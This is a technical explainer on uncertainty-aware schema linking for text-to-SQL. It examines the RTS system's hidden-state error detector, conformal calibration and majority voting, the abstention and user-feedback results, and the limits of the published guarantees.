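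On benchmarks this small, the saving hardly matters, since a typical schema takes up only 312 tokens. Richardson also tested a company data warehouse with 97 tables and an 8,246-token schema, where choosing tables saves more but is much harder. The 15 tables that best matched the question's wording included every needed table for only 44% of questions. A selection of up to 16 that left room for linked tables raised this to 59%. With these scores, a 95% guarantee would require passing far more than 16 tables to the SQL writer.

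## Detecting the first wrong token during schema linking

A linker that passes on every plausible table can give the SQL writer a lot of text it doesn't need. Alternatively, the linker can write a short list of tables while a second program checks for mistakes as it writes. Chen and colleagues built a system of this kind called Reliable Text-to-SQL (RTS). It reads the linker's internal activity at every token and raises a warning when the next token looks wrong. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026), which deals with undocumented databases, cites RTS as the closest earlier work on abstention in text-to-SQL.

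### Why token probabilities give little warning

The linker in RTS is DeepSeek-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions paired with the correct tables or columns. It reads a question and the schema, then writes the table or column names one token at a time.

RTS restricts the linker to tokens that occur in the database's table names, plus those that separate the names and end the list. This stops the model from writing `salaries` for the racing database, but it could still invent a name by joining pieces of real ones, such as `lapraces`. A stricter rule would allow only tokens that continue a real name. Under either rule, the model can still omit a table or include the wrong one.

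The probability a model assigns to the token it has just written is a poor guide to whether that token is wrong. Chen and colleagues recorded these probabilities on BIRD's development questions and found them concentrated near 1 for both right and wrong tokens. Fine-tuning is the likely cause, because it rewards the model for putting all its probability on the one reference answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that probability-based methods are useless for this task, but their evidence does not establish this. If right tokens typically had a probability of 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.99, a threshold between the two would still separate them well. The paper does not report an AUROC for token probability, which would show how well it separates right tokens from wrong ones.

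Hasson and Guo (2025), in *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, tested whether token probabilities could identify wrong names in complete queries written by OmniSQL-7B, a model trained for text-to-SQL. The average log-probability of the tokens in a name had an AUROC of 0.50 for wrong table names and 0.49 for wrong column names, no better than chance. They also trained a classifier on 72 features of the query and schema, such as whether a name exists in the database. Its AUROC was 0.77 over all parts of a query, but only 0.48 for tables and 0.57 for columns. The table figures are imprecise because the test had about 300 queries and fewer than 5% of the table names were wrong, which probably means about 30 mistakes.

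Somov and Tutubalina found token probabilities more informative in some fine-tuned models. They scored each query by its most uncertain token and tested the score on databases absent from training. With T5-large, an older model, their rule rejected 80% of the wrong queries and, by calculation from the published averages, 34% of the right ones. With Llama 3 8B, which is closer in design to DeepSeek-7B, it rejected 76% of the wrong queries and 61% of the right ones. Token probabilities are therefore a weak guide to errors in models like the one in RTS, though they may still be of some use.

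### Branching points

To train a detector, Chen and colleagues first had to define where a list goes wrong. Write *g*(*i*) for the *i*-th token the model generates and *c*(*i*) for the *i*-th token of the correct list. Token *b* is a *branching point* if

*g*(*b*) ≠ *c*(*b*), and *g*(*i*) = *c*(*i*) for every *i* < *b*.

In the racing example, the user asks which race had the fastest first lap, and the reference list is `lapTimes, races`. Suppose the model takes "race" to mean `raceId`, which `lapTimes` already contains, and ends its list after `lapTimes`. The table assumes the model splits `lapTimes` into two tokens.

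| Position | Correct token | Model's token | Branching point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lap` | `lap` | No |
| 2 | `Times` | `Times` | No |
| 3 | comma | end of list | Yes |
| 4 | `races` | `races` | No |
| 5 | end of list | end of list | No |

Without correction, the model would have stopped at position 3. The last two rows come from *teacher forcing*, in which the researchers replace the wrong token with the correct one, here the comma, and let the model continue. If it had then written `drivers` at position 4, that would have been a second branching point, and they would have corrected it too. The end of the list has to count as a token, because otherwise a list that stops too early would match the reference at every position it contains.

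The two readings of "race" diverge at the branching point in this example, so that is also the right place to ask the user a question. The same is true of a column choice that Chen and colleagues take from another BIRD database. Even with the database's description, it is unclear whether `EdOps` or `Rtype` holds the type of education. A model that picks the wrong column makes its error at the first token of the name, and the later tokens only complete that name.

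Chen and colleagues counted branching points in the wrong lists that their linker produced on BIRD's development questions. More than 90% of these lists had only one or two, so a person could repair most of them by correcting a token or two. This is partly because the typical BIRD question needs two tables, which leaves few places to go wrong. Chen and colleagues also observe that correcting every branching point produces the correct list, which is true by construction because teacher forcing continues until the list matches.

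#### Lists in a different order

For the SQL writer, `races, lapTimes` and `lapTimes, races` are the same list. Chen and colleagues ignore order when they score finished lists, but their definition of a branching point compares tokens position by position. Taken literally, that definition counts a list with the right tables in a different order as wrong at its first token. Order also changes where a real mistake is recorded. If the reference list began with `races`, the model that wrote only `lapTimes` would branch at position 1 instead of position 3.

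The description of RTS gives no rule for ordering the reference lists. A consistent order, such as the order of the tables in the schema, would largely solve the problem, because fine-tuning would teach the linker to follow it. If the order varied, the detector would learn to warn about harmless differences in order, and the system would abstain more often than necessary. Another solution would be to accept any token that begins the name of a needed table not yet listed.

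### Training a detector on hidden states

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state*, a vector of numbers passed to the next layer, and the model calculates its token probabilities from the last hidden state. The hidden states can therefore contain information about a likely mistake that doesn't show in the probabilities. The small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained to choose between answering and abstaining relied on this possibility.

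Chen and colleagues build the training data and the detector as follows:

1. Run the linker on questions with known correct lists, including questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong.
2. Compare its tokens with the correct ones, and label each token 1 if it is a branching point and 0 if it isn't.
3. Save the token's hidden state from every layer, together with the label.
4. For each layer, train a separate classifier to predict the label from that layer's hidden state. Each classifier is a neural network with just two layers of its own.

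In a model with 30 layers, the five tokens of the racing list would give 150 hidden states, five for each classifier. One of these tokens is a branching point, but the proportion across a benchmark is much lower because most lists have none.

Each classifier needed only about 10% of a benchmark's training questions, or roughly 940 for BIRD. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the linker on that training set, and they don't say whether they held these questions out. If they didn't, the linker had already seen the correct lists, so it would make fewer mistakes on these questions than on new ones, and its hidden states might differ too. The calibration data would have the same flaw, since they come from the same pool.

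Teacher forcing also limits the classifiers' training data to tokens that follow a correct partial list, because it corrects each mistake before the linker continues. In use, when the detector misses a mistake, the linker continues from a wrong list. The training data includes no examples of this, so the classifiers' scores for later tokens are less trustworthy.

### From a probability to a set of labels

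Each classifier gives a probability that the current token is a branching point. RTS uses split conformal prediction to turn this probability into a prediction set, with "branching" and "not branching" as the candidate labels. Each layer's calibration set consists of held-out tokens. The nonconformity score is again 1 minus the probability of the correct label, and the threshold ε is the calibration score at the usual rank. A new token's prediction set contains each label whose probability is at least 1 − ε.

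If the classifier gives a token a 5% probability of being a branching point, the token's score is 0.05 when the correct label is "not branching" and 0.95 when it is "branching". A confident mistake therefore produces a high score. With 199 calibration tokens and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 180th lowest score. The next table shows the prediction sets for an accurate classifier with a threshold of 0.30 and a poor one with a threshold of 0.80.

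| Probability of "branching" | Set when ε = 0.30 | Set when ε = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Not branching | Not branching |
| 0.40 | Empty | Both labels |
| 0.85 | Branching | Branching |

If the two labels have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, the prediction set is empty with the accurate classifier, because a label must have a probability of at least 0.70 to be included. With the poor classifier, the threshold is only 0.20, so the set includes both labels.

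Chen and colleagues describe sets that contain one label or both, but empty sets matter more in practice. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, a set can contain both labels only if the threshold is at least 0.5, and can be empty only if the threshold is below 0.5. The threshold falls below 0.5 whenever the classifier gives the correct label more than half the probability on at least 180 of the 199 tokens, which is easy when nearly all tokens are "not branching". Tokens the classifier is unsure about then tend to produce empty sets. RTS raises a warning only if "branching" is in the final set, so an empty set counts towards letting the token through. A developer could treat empty sets as warnings instead. This would keep the coverage guarantee, since adding "branching" to an empty set can't remove the correct label, but it would cause more abstentions.

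The published formula for the threshold also seems to contain a misprint. For *n* calibration tokens, it rounds up the fraction (*n* + 1)(1 − α)/*n* instead of the rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α). With 199 tokens and α = 0.1, the fraction is about 0.905, which rounds up to 1 and makes the threshold the highest calibration score. A single confident mistake in the calibration data would then put both labels in nearly every prediction set, and the system would warn at almost every token. The reported results show far fewer warnings, so the experiments presumably used the standard formula.

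If the calibration tokens and the new token are exchangeable, the set from one layer contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%. This probability is an average over all tokens, of which branching points are a small minority. RTS then combines the sets from several layers by a form of voting. Chen and colleagues also describe a variant for tokens that aren't exchangeable, which gives more weight to calibration tokens whose hidden states are similar to the new token's.

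### How well the linker and the detector work

Chen and colleagues tested the linker and the detector on BIRD and Spider. The linker always wrote its most probable token, so others could reproduce its lists. In the table, *exact match* is the share of lists that contain every needed name and no others. *Precision* is the average share of listed names that the question needs, and *recall* is the average share of needed names that the linker lists.

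| Benchmark and names | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, tables | 79.70% | 92.85% | 95.00% | 0.972 |
| BIRD, columns | 75.32% | 89.87% | 88.79% | 0.967 |
| Spider development, tables | 93.71% | 98.17% | 96.95% | 0.984 |
| Spider development, columns | 88.98% | 94.41% | 94.09% | 0.969 |
| Spider test, tables | 92.72% | 97.64% | 96.74% | 0.979 |
| Spider test, columns | 87.99% | 92.21% | 93.02% | 0.966 |

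On BIRD, the linker's base risk is about 20% for tables and 25% for columns, counting both missing and unnecessary names as errors. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the linker simple, and say that methods using extra information, such as sample column values, link more accurately.

The detector's AUROC is an average over the layers that RTS uses, by default the five whose classifiers ranked the calibration tokens best. It is about 0.97 on BIRD, much higher than the 0.82 that Richardson reached for complete queries with two large verifiers, but the detector has an easier task, because many tokens involve no real choice. In the racing database, for example, a model that has written `lap` can sensibly continue only with `Times`. The classifiers can give such tokens very low scores, which raises the AUROC. A harder test would include only the tokens where a new name begins or the list could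 end.

Because branching points are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 lists contain 1,000 tokens, of which 25 are branching points. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of the other tokens would raise about 20 false alarms, nearly as many as there are branching points. In the table-linking test on BIRD, the full system abstained unnecessarily on roughly 13% of all questions.

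### What the method requires

RTS can only monitor a linker whose hidden states are accessible, which in practice means an open-weight model or one that the developer runs. Commercial providers often reveal much less. Richardson notes that Anthropic doesn't provide even token log-probabilities. However, the model that writes the SQL from the linker's list can still be a commercial one. The classifiers also work only with the linker they were trained on. A developer who replaces or retrains the linker has to collect new hidden states, train new classifiers and calibrate them again.

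The method also needs questions whose correct tables and columns are known. A program can extract these from reference queries. Benchmarks supply both questions and queries, but most working databases have only a log of past SQL. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a question to each logged query, written by a person or generated by a language model. Generated questions may be easier than real ones. A model given `ORDER BY lapTimes.milliseconds` might include "in milliseconds" in its question, which few users would do. Calibrating on such questions could make the detector look more reliable than it is.

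Text-to-SQL has improved since these experiments. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* reports that the top BIRD leaderboard scores rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% now, and that the strongest general models score in the mid-80s. These scores measure finished queries, not linking, which remains hard for small models. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) describes a pilot study in which the newer Qwen3-8B had to explore each BIRD database without seeing its schema in advance. Linking errors stayed high in every version of the procedure the study compared.

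A more accurate linker would leave the detector with fewer mistakes to learn from. At the 20% error rate on BIRD's tables, 940 labelled questions give about 190 wrong lists. If the linker got only 5% of its lists wrong, the same questions would give 47, and a developer would need about 3,800 labelled questions to get 190.

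## Combining the layers' predictions, and what the guarantee covers

For each token the linker writes, RTS combines five prediction sets, one from each layer it uses, into one decision to warn or continue. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) provides the rules for combining them. Its theorems are sound, but they guarantee much less about wrong tokens than one might infer from the measured detection rates.

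### The majority vote

The system could keep every label that appears in any of the five sets. This union contains the correct label at least as often as any single set does, but one uncertain layer is enough to add "branching" and trigger a warning. If the system instead keeps only the labels that all five sets contain, one overconfident layer can remove the correct label. With an error level α of 0.10 per layer, the guarantee for this intersection falls to 1 − 5α, or 50%. A vote is a compromise between the two. *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) explains that voting limits the influence of any one poor predictor.

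The vote keeps a label if more than a fraction θ of the *n* layers include it. If each layer's set misses the correct label with probability at most α, the vote misses it with probability at most α/(1 − θ). The proof takes four steps:

1. For each layer, write 1 if its set misses the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of this number is at most α.
2. Let *A* be the average of these numbers, which is the share of layers that miss. Its expected value is also at most α, whether or not the layers tend to make the same mistakes.
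3. The vote drops the correct label only if at most a fraction θ of the layers include it, which means that *A* is at least 1 − θ.
4. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. The chance that *A* reaches 1 − θ is therefore at most α/(1 − θ).

At θ = 1/2, the bound on the probability of missing the correct label is 2α. RTS uses α = 0.10, so the combined set contains the correct label with probability at least 80%, compared with 90% for a single layer. Voting may work better in practice, but it weakens the formal guarantee.

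With five layers the bound is slightly better, because the correct label loses only if at least three layers miss it. Step 4 can then use 3/5 instead of 1/2, which gives 16.7%. This bound can't be lowered without further assumptions. Suppose exactly three layers miss the correct label on one token in six, with the misses split equally among the five layers, and no layer misses on any other token. Each layer is then wrong on 10% of tokens, as allowed, and the vote is wrong on 16.7%.

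If all five layers always gave the same set, voting would leave the error rate at 10%. If their mistakes were independent, three or more layers would miss on only 0.9% of tokens. Chen and colleagues mention a bound for the independent case, exp(−2*n*(1/2 − α)²), which shrinks quickly as layers are added, but with five layers it is still 20%, no better than the general bound. Independence is also implausible here, since each layer computes its hidden state from the one before and all five classifiers judge the same token.

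Another theorem limits the size of the combined set to twice the average size of the individual sets. When there are only two labels, the combined set can never hold more than two anyway, so the limit matters only if the individual sets average fewer than one label, which requires at least one of them to be empty.

### Shuffling the layers

RTS uses a stricter version of the vote. It puts the layers in random order and takes a vote after adding each one, first with one layer, then with two, and so on up to all five. A label stays in the final set only if it passes every vote. The last vote is the ordinary majority vote over all five layers, so the final set never contains a label that the ordinary vote would have dropped, and it is sometimes smaller.

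The bound remains 2α even though the correct label could be lost in any of the five votes. This follows from a stronger form of Markov's inequality, which *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) states for exchangeable quantities. It bounds the probability that their running average ever reaches a given level, and the bound is the same as Markov's for a single average. The layers aren't exchangeable, because some classifiers are better than others, but shuffling them makes every order equally probable, so the inequality applies.

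Suppose three of the five sets contain "branching". The ordinary vote always warns. Gasparin and Ramdas require more than half of the layers to include "branching" at every stage, so it is kept in 20% of shuffles. RTS requires at least half, which raises the chance to 50%. If four sets contain "branching", the chances are 60% and 80%.

Smaller sets can therefore help or hurt, since removing "branching" cancels a warning whether or not the system needed it. Because of the shuffle, the same question can also produce a warning on one run and none on the next. Gasparin and Ramdas recommend randomisation for automated pipelines but advise against it where people analyse the data, because they could rerun the procedure until they get a result they like. A user could similarly repeat a question after an abstention until the system answers.

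The published algorithm appears to contain another misprint. It starts with an empty set and then takes intersections, so a literal implementation would never issue a warning. The starting set has to contain both labels.

### Detection and needless warnings in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested the combined detector on BIRD. The *detection rate*, which they call coverage, is the share of branching points that the detector flags. The *extra abstention rate* is the number of ordinary tokens it flags, divided by the number of all tokens.

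As they varied α, the detection rate stayed above the theoretical line on their plot and hardly changed for α below 0.15. Under their own definitions, raising α reduces both detection and needless warnings, although they write that it could increase both. A higher α lowers the cut-off for nonconformity scores, so a label needs a higher probability to enter a set. "Branching" then enters fewer sets, and the system warns less often. An owner who wants to miss fewer mistakes should lower α.

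In a second test, Chen and colleagues fixed α at 0.10 and varied the number of layers used for table linking. Detection was nearly constant with either vote. Needless warnings were constant with the shuffled vote, but with the ordinary vote they fluctuated when there were few layers and increased when there were many. RTS adds layers from highest AUROC to lowest, so using more layers brings in weaker classifiers, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary vote is more vulnerable to them. This is a better argument for shuffling than the theorem, which gives both votes the same bound.

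### A promise about the average token

The theorem bounds the detector's mistakes over all tokens, and very few tokens are branching points, so a detector can satisfy the guarantee while missing every branching point. Chen and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. The linker gets about a fifth of BIRD's table lists wrong, and most wrong lists have one or two branching points. If a typical list has 15 tokens, about 2% of all tokens are branching points. A detector that never warns is then right on about 98% of tokens, which satisfies both the 90% guarantee for a single layer and the 80% guarantee for the vote.

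Calibration does not rule out a detector that never flags a branching point. Suppose a useless classifier gives every token a 1% probability of being a branching point. Among 199 calibration tokens, four are branching points with a nonconformity score of 0.99, and the other 195 have a score of 0.01. The 180th lowest score is 0.01, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.99 to enter a set, and every set will contain only "not branching".

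The classifiers in RTS are far better than this, so the system catches most mistakes. Its high detection rate is an empirical result about those classifiers on those benchmarks. The theoretical line on the plot refers to all tokens taken together, so it is not a guarantee for the branching points plotted against it.

The theorem can cover branching points if α is very small. The vote may miss the correct label on up to 2α of all tokens, and in the worst case all of these misses are at branching points. If branching points are 2% of tokens, limiting the misses to a tenth of branching points requires 2α ≤ 0.002, or α ≤ 0.001. Each layer would then need at least 999 calibration tokens.

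Rare labels cause the same problem elsewhere. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, calibrated an image classifier to 90% coverage on ImageNet and measured 89.8% on average. Coverage was 99.2% for flamingos but only 50.8% for water jugs. They also cite earlier work on classification with few labels, in which standard calibration tended to cover the common label too often and the rare one too seldom.

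### Calibrating on branching tokens alone

This can be fixed by giving "branching" its own threshold, set only from tokens known to be branching points. Suppose the calibration set contains 99 of them and α is 0.10 for each layer. The layer's threshold is then the tenth lowest probability of "branching" that its classifier gave these tokens, say 0.15, and the layer includes "branching" whenever a token's probability is at least 0.15. By the rank argument, a new branching point has at least a 90% chance of meeting the threshold, however rare branching points are. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses separate thresholds in this way for decisions between two labels of unequal frequency.

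The proof for the vote still holds if every probability in it refers to branching points only. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) calibrates each set at half the desired error level, so that the majority vote's error rate stays within the desired level for every label. To guarantee detecting 90% of branching points, RTS would therefore need α = 0.05 in each layer. The threshold for "not branching" can stay as it is, because RTS warns whenever the final set contains "branching", whether or not it also contains "not branching".

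At α = 0.05, each layer needs at least 19 branching points for calibration, and more would be advisable. Ding and colleagues calculate that with ten examples of a label and a 90% target, the true coverage for that label has about an 11% chance of being below 80%. The 940 or so labelled BIRD questions that RTS uses should contain a few hundred branching points, but the classifiers need most of them for training.

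The other drawback is false alarms, which this guarantee doesn't limit. A threshold low enough to catch nearly all branching points also flags some ordinary tokens. If the combined detector flagged each ordinary token independently with 3% probability, it would interrupt more than a third of correct 15-token lists. Only better classifiers can reduce false alarms without missing more branching points.

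A developer can divide the tokens further. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe *Mondrian conformal prediction*, which calibrates separately within groups defined by the input, the label or both. Tokens that begin a table name could have a different threshold from those that continue one, and each database could have its own. Every group needs enough calibration tokens, and dividing the branching points soon leaves too few in each group.

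### From one token to a whole list

The SQL writer needs a whole list of tables, so a guarantee for one token isn't enough. With α = 0.10, the vote can miss the correct label with a probability of up to 0.20 at each token. Adding these bounds over 15 tokens limits the probability of at least one miss to 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If each token's guarantee held regardless of what happened at earlier tokens, the probability of no misses would be at least 0.8^15, but that is only 3.5%. *CoVeR* (2025) describes the same decay, (1 − α)^*L* over *L* tokens, in earlier methods that calibrate each step of text generation.

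Adding the error bounds for the 15 sets guarantees that all of them contain the correct label with at least 90% probability only if 15 × 2α ≤ 0.10. This makes α at most 1/300, or about 0.0033, and requires at least 299 calibration points. With exactly 299, the cut-off is the highest calibration score, so one confident mistake in the calibration data would put both labels in nearly every set, and the system would warn almost constantly.

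Chen and colleagues nevertheless compare the share of fully correct lists with the 80% bound, and report that RTS exceeds it. The bound applies to the average token, while the measured share counts whole lists, and only those that the system didn't stop. The 80% target is also too easy, because without any detector the linker got 94% of the table lists right on Spider's development questions and 79.7% on BIRD.

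#### One score per question

A developer can give each question a single score instead of adding up tokens. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robots That Ask For Help* for robots that carry out a task in several steps. A language model proposes actions at each step, and if more than one remains in the prediction set, the robot asks a person to choose. For each calibration task, the researchers recorded the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. They set one threshold from these values and applied it at every step of a new task. If the lowest probability for a correct action reaches the threshold, the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task even though its steps depend on one another.

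In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's partly unstated preferences. It achieved 74% success against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. The guarantee required frequent human help, at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses one worst-case score in the same way to translate instructions into formal logic, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses one for robots.

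A linker that only has to answer or abstain could use an even simpler score, although Chen and colleagues didn't test one. At each token, the system would compute the median of the five layers' probabilities of "branching". The median reaches a threshold exactly when at least three of the probabilities do, so it reproduces a majority vote in which all layers share one threshold. The question's score would be the highest median at any token, and the system would stop as soon as a median reached the threshold.

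The developer would run the linker on the calibration questions without correcting it, record each score, and choose the highest threshold that satisfies the abstention rule for the overall error rate, counting each wrong list returned as a wrong answer. Neither the voting theorem's factor of 2 nor the number of tokens weakens this guarantee. To bound the error rate among the lists returned, the developer can use the same score with fixed-sequence testing.

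### Dependent tokens and reused calibration data

Scoring whole questions also solves a problem with using tokens as calibration points. Tokens from one list share a question, a schema and the linker's earlier output, so a confusing question can make several of them difficult at once. If the calibration set contains no other tokens from a new token's list, the new token is not interchangeable with the tokens in that set.

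Dependence also makes the calibration set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 100 questions supply 1,500 tokens. If the tokens were independent, a layer's coverage at α = 0.10 would have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points from one calibration set to another. If all the tokens in a list succeeded or failed together, the standard deviation would be about 3 points, the same as with 100 independent tokens. Chen and colleagues offer a variant for tokens that aren't exchangeable, but its bound includes correction terms that they don't calculate.

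RTS also ranks the classifiers by their AUROC on the calibration tokens, keeps the best five, and then sets their thresholds with the same tokens. A classifier can rank highly partly by chance. Its scores on the calibration tokens will then be better than its scores on new tokens, and its threshold will exclude the correct label too often.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, study a similar case, in which a developer chooses the predictor with the smallest prediction sets. They quote an earlier result that, with *m* candidates and *n* independent calibration points, the choice lowers coverage by at most

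(√(½ ln(2*m*)) + 1/3)/√*n* − (1 − α)/*n*.

For 30 layers, this is 4.5 percentage points with 1,500 tokens, but 17 points with 99, the number of branching points in the earlier example. RTS chooses five layers by AUROC instead of one by set size, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem, and the actual loss may be much smaller. However, the majority vote would double that loss. Gasparin and Ramdas show that when layers have different error rates, the bound on the vote's error rate is twice their average. If each layer missed the correct label on 14.5% of tokens instead of 10%, the bound would rise from 20% to 29%.

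The easiest remedy is to rank the layers on separate labelled questions. When labels are scarce, Liang and colleagues have methods for correcting for the selection without splitting the data. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) shows how to recalibrate after choosing among several prediction sets, but it requires a selection rule that doesn't depend on the calibration data, so it would not fix the ranking in RTS.

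## What happens after a warning, and whether the SQL is then right

A warning marks a single token, such as `dri`, which means nothing to a user, so RTS first identifies the table or column the token belongs to. It can then stop, use a second model to check the suspect table, or ask the user about it.

### From a token to a table

Chen and colleagues find the suspect table as follows:

1. Read the tokens before the flagged one as a list of table names.
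2. Add the flagged token and read the list again. If a new table has appeared, it is the suspect.
3. If no new table has appeared, let the linker continue until it completes another name, and treat that table as the suspect.
4. If the linker ends the list first, treat the last table as the suspect.

Suppose the linker has written `lapTimes`, a comma and `dri`, and the detector flags `dri`. That is only part of a name, so the linker continues until it has written `drivers`, which becomes the suspect name.

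The last step works badly when the linker has left a table out. In the racing example, the linker takes "race" to mean `raceId` and ends its list after `lapTimes`. The detector may correctly flag the end of the list, but the procedure then names `lapTimes`, which the query does need. The user can correctly confirm that `lapTimes` is relevant, and `races` will still be missing. It would be better to ask whether the query needs any other table.

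### Stopping, or asking a second model

Chen and colleagues tested the first two responses on BIRD's development questions, running table linking and column linking separately. The second model's answer rates are calculated from the published abstention rates.

| Response | Names | Answer rate | Correct lists among those returned | Needed abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
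| Stop | Tables | 68.13% | 98.89% | 19.10% | 12.77% |
| Stop | Columns | 64.46% | 97.38% | 22.01% | 13.53% |
| Second model | Tables | 86.90% | 90.80% | 10.90% | 2.20% |
| Second model | Columns | 79.68% | 89.76% | 14.34% | 5.98% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. An abstention is needed if the linker's own list would have been wrong, and needless if it would have been right. The paper's formulas for these two rates appear to be swapped, since each matches the text's definition of the other. The results are consistent with the text. Without a detector, the linker gets 20.3% of table lists wrong. The needed abstentions and the few wrong lists that RTS returned add up to 19.9%, close to that share, whereas swapping the two rates would give 13.5%.

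When RTS stops at every warning, 1.1% of the table lists it returns are wrong. Without abstention, 20.3% would be wrong, so even a perfect detector would have to abstain on about 19.4% of questions to match that 1.1% error rate. RTS abstained on 31.9%, and two in five of those abstentions were needless. For columns, the minimum abstention rate is 22.7%, and RTS abstained on 35.5%.

The second model is another copy of DeepSeek-7B, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the BIRD and Spider training sets to judge whether tables or columns are relevant to a question. RTS stops only if this model rejects the suspect table or column. Otherwise, the linker continues.

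This removed 83% of the needless table abstentions, but also 43% of the needed ones. The error rate among the returned lists rose from 1.1% to 9.2%. For every 100 questions, the owner gets about 11 more correct lists and 7 or 8 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong list is less than about 1.5 times the benefit of a correct one.

The second model judged 92% of tables correctly in a separate test on BIRD, but suspect tables are probably harder to judge than average. It shares its base model and training questions with the linker, so it may misread the same questions. It can also miss omissions, because it can correctly approve the last table in a list that is incomplete.

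### Asking the user

In the third response, RTS asks the user whether each suspect table is relevant. If the user confirms one, the linker continues with that table's name. If the user rejects them all, RTS asks for the correct name. Chen and colleagues tested this with table linking first and column linking second.

With feedback, the share of BIRD questions with a correct table list rose from 79.7% to 96.9%, and the share with correct columns rose from 75.3% to 96.0%. These figures cover all questions, because the system no longer abstains. It requested feedback on 32.6% of questions, including 13.65% where the linker would have been right without it. On Spider's development questions, it requested feedback on 14.6%, and more than half of those requests were unnecessary.

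The combined process interrupted fewer BIRD questions than column linking alone, which had stopped on 35.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to table and column warnings tending to occur on the same questions. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because adding table warnings to the same column warnings can't reduce the number of questions interrupted. Column linking probably raised fewer warnings because it now started from corrected tables.

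The researchers seem to have assumed that the feedback in this test was correct, so they also ran a user study. They took 100 BIRD questions at three levels of difficulty and asked ten students with no SQL experience and ten proficient in SQL whether given tables and columns were relevant.

| Group | Tables, simple | Tables, moderate | Tables, challenging | Columns, simple | Columns, moderate | Columns, challenging |
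|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100% | 96% | 93% | 100% | 92% | 89% |
| Proficient in SQL | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

With the beginners' answers, 96.2% of table lists and 93.3% of column lists were correct, compared with 98.3% and 95.8% for the proficient group. Chen and colleagues attribute the beginners' difficulty partly to the display, which showed the schema as database code, and partly to abbreviated names such as `T-BIL` for total blood bilirubin.

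The study measured whether people can read a schema, which is only part of what RTS requires of them. Participants judged other people's questions, so they couldn't settle what "race" meant. A real user knows the intended meaning, but a beginner who rejects a suspect table may not be able to name the right one. Needless requests are also risky, because a mistaken reply can make a correct list wrong.

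### A correct schema and a wrong query

Chen and colleagues then gave the schemas corrected by feedback to two models fine-tuned to write SQL. The table shows execution accuracy on BIRD. The first row shows the best published result they cite for each model, without feedback.

| Schema | DeepSeek-7B | CodeS-15B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier published method | 55.8% | 58.47% |
| RTS with feedback | 64.72% | 65.19% |
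| Perfect schema | 66.21% | 66.27% |

Feedback brought both models within 1.5 percentage points of their results with a perfect schema. But even with a perfect schema, about a third of the queries were wrong. A model that has the right racing tables and columns can still sort the laps in the wrong direction or leave out the filter that restricts them to the first lap.

A guarantee on the schema doesn't carry over to the SQL. If an owner could guarantee that at most 5% of schemas were wrong, but the SQL writer failed on 34% of questions with a correct schema, up to 37% of the final queries could be wrong. Calibrating the linker doesn't limit the SQL writer's 34% failure rate. A linking error also doesn't always make the SQL wrong. A list with one unnecessary table counts as a linking error, but the SQL writer may ignore the extra table and write a correct query.

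Chen and colleagues point out that RTS's 65.19% is close to the 66.95% of a leading method based on Google's much larger Gemini model. But RTS had help on about a third of the questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model is nearly as good on its own. Chen and colleagues don't report execution accuracy for the version that stops at every warning, and an owner would need that figure to judge automatic abstention.

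### Impossible and ambiguous questions

Some questions have no correct schema because the database lacks the data needed to answer them, such as drivers' salaries in the racing database. RTS learns to detect departures from a correct list of tables and columns, which these questions don't have. BIRD and Spider don't test for this.

Lee and colleagues included unanswerable questions in TrustSQL. Some require a missing column that would fit naturally into the database, and others require a task SQL can't perform, such as finding which features most influence attendance at a show. TrustSQL deducts ten points for a wrong answer, so trying an answerable question raises the expected score only if the query has more than a 91% chance of being right.

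One of their systems screened out impossible questions and then wrote SQL with a prompted language model. On a flight-information dataset with 476 answerable and 476 impossible questions, it scored 88.9% with no penalty and −2.5% with a ten-point penalty. Adding a model that checked each finished query changed these scores to 54.5% and 51.4%. The scores imply that the checker cut wrong answers from 87 to 3. It also rejected many correct queries, leaving at most 46 of the 476 answerable questions with a correct query.

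This was one of only two results above the 50% that a system scores by refusing every question. The other was on Spider, where the scores imply that the system answered only one of 1,054 questions and got it right.

Somov and Tutubalina found that their entropy-based rule was more likely to detect errors caused by irrelevant questions than errors in writing the SQL. A high detection rate on a test containing both kinds of error can therefore hide poor detection of wrong queries.

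Ambiguous questions need a different response, because the user can make them answerable. *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba that looks for ambiguity before any SQL is written. In one example, a user asks how many racing drivers born since the Vietnam War ended have been "ranked 2". That phrase could refer to a `position` or a `rank` column, and the end of the war could mean March 1973 or April 1975.

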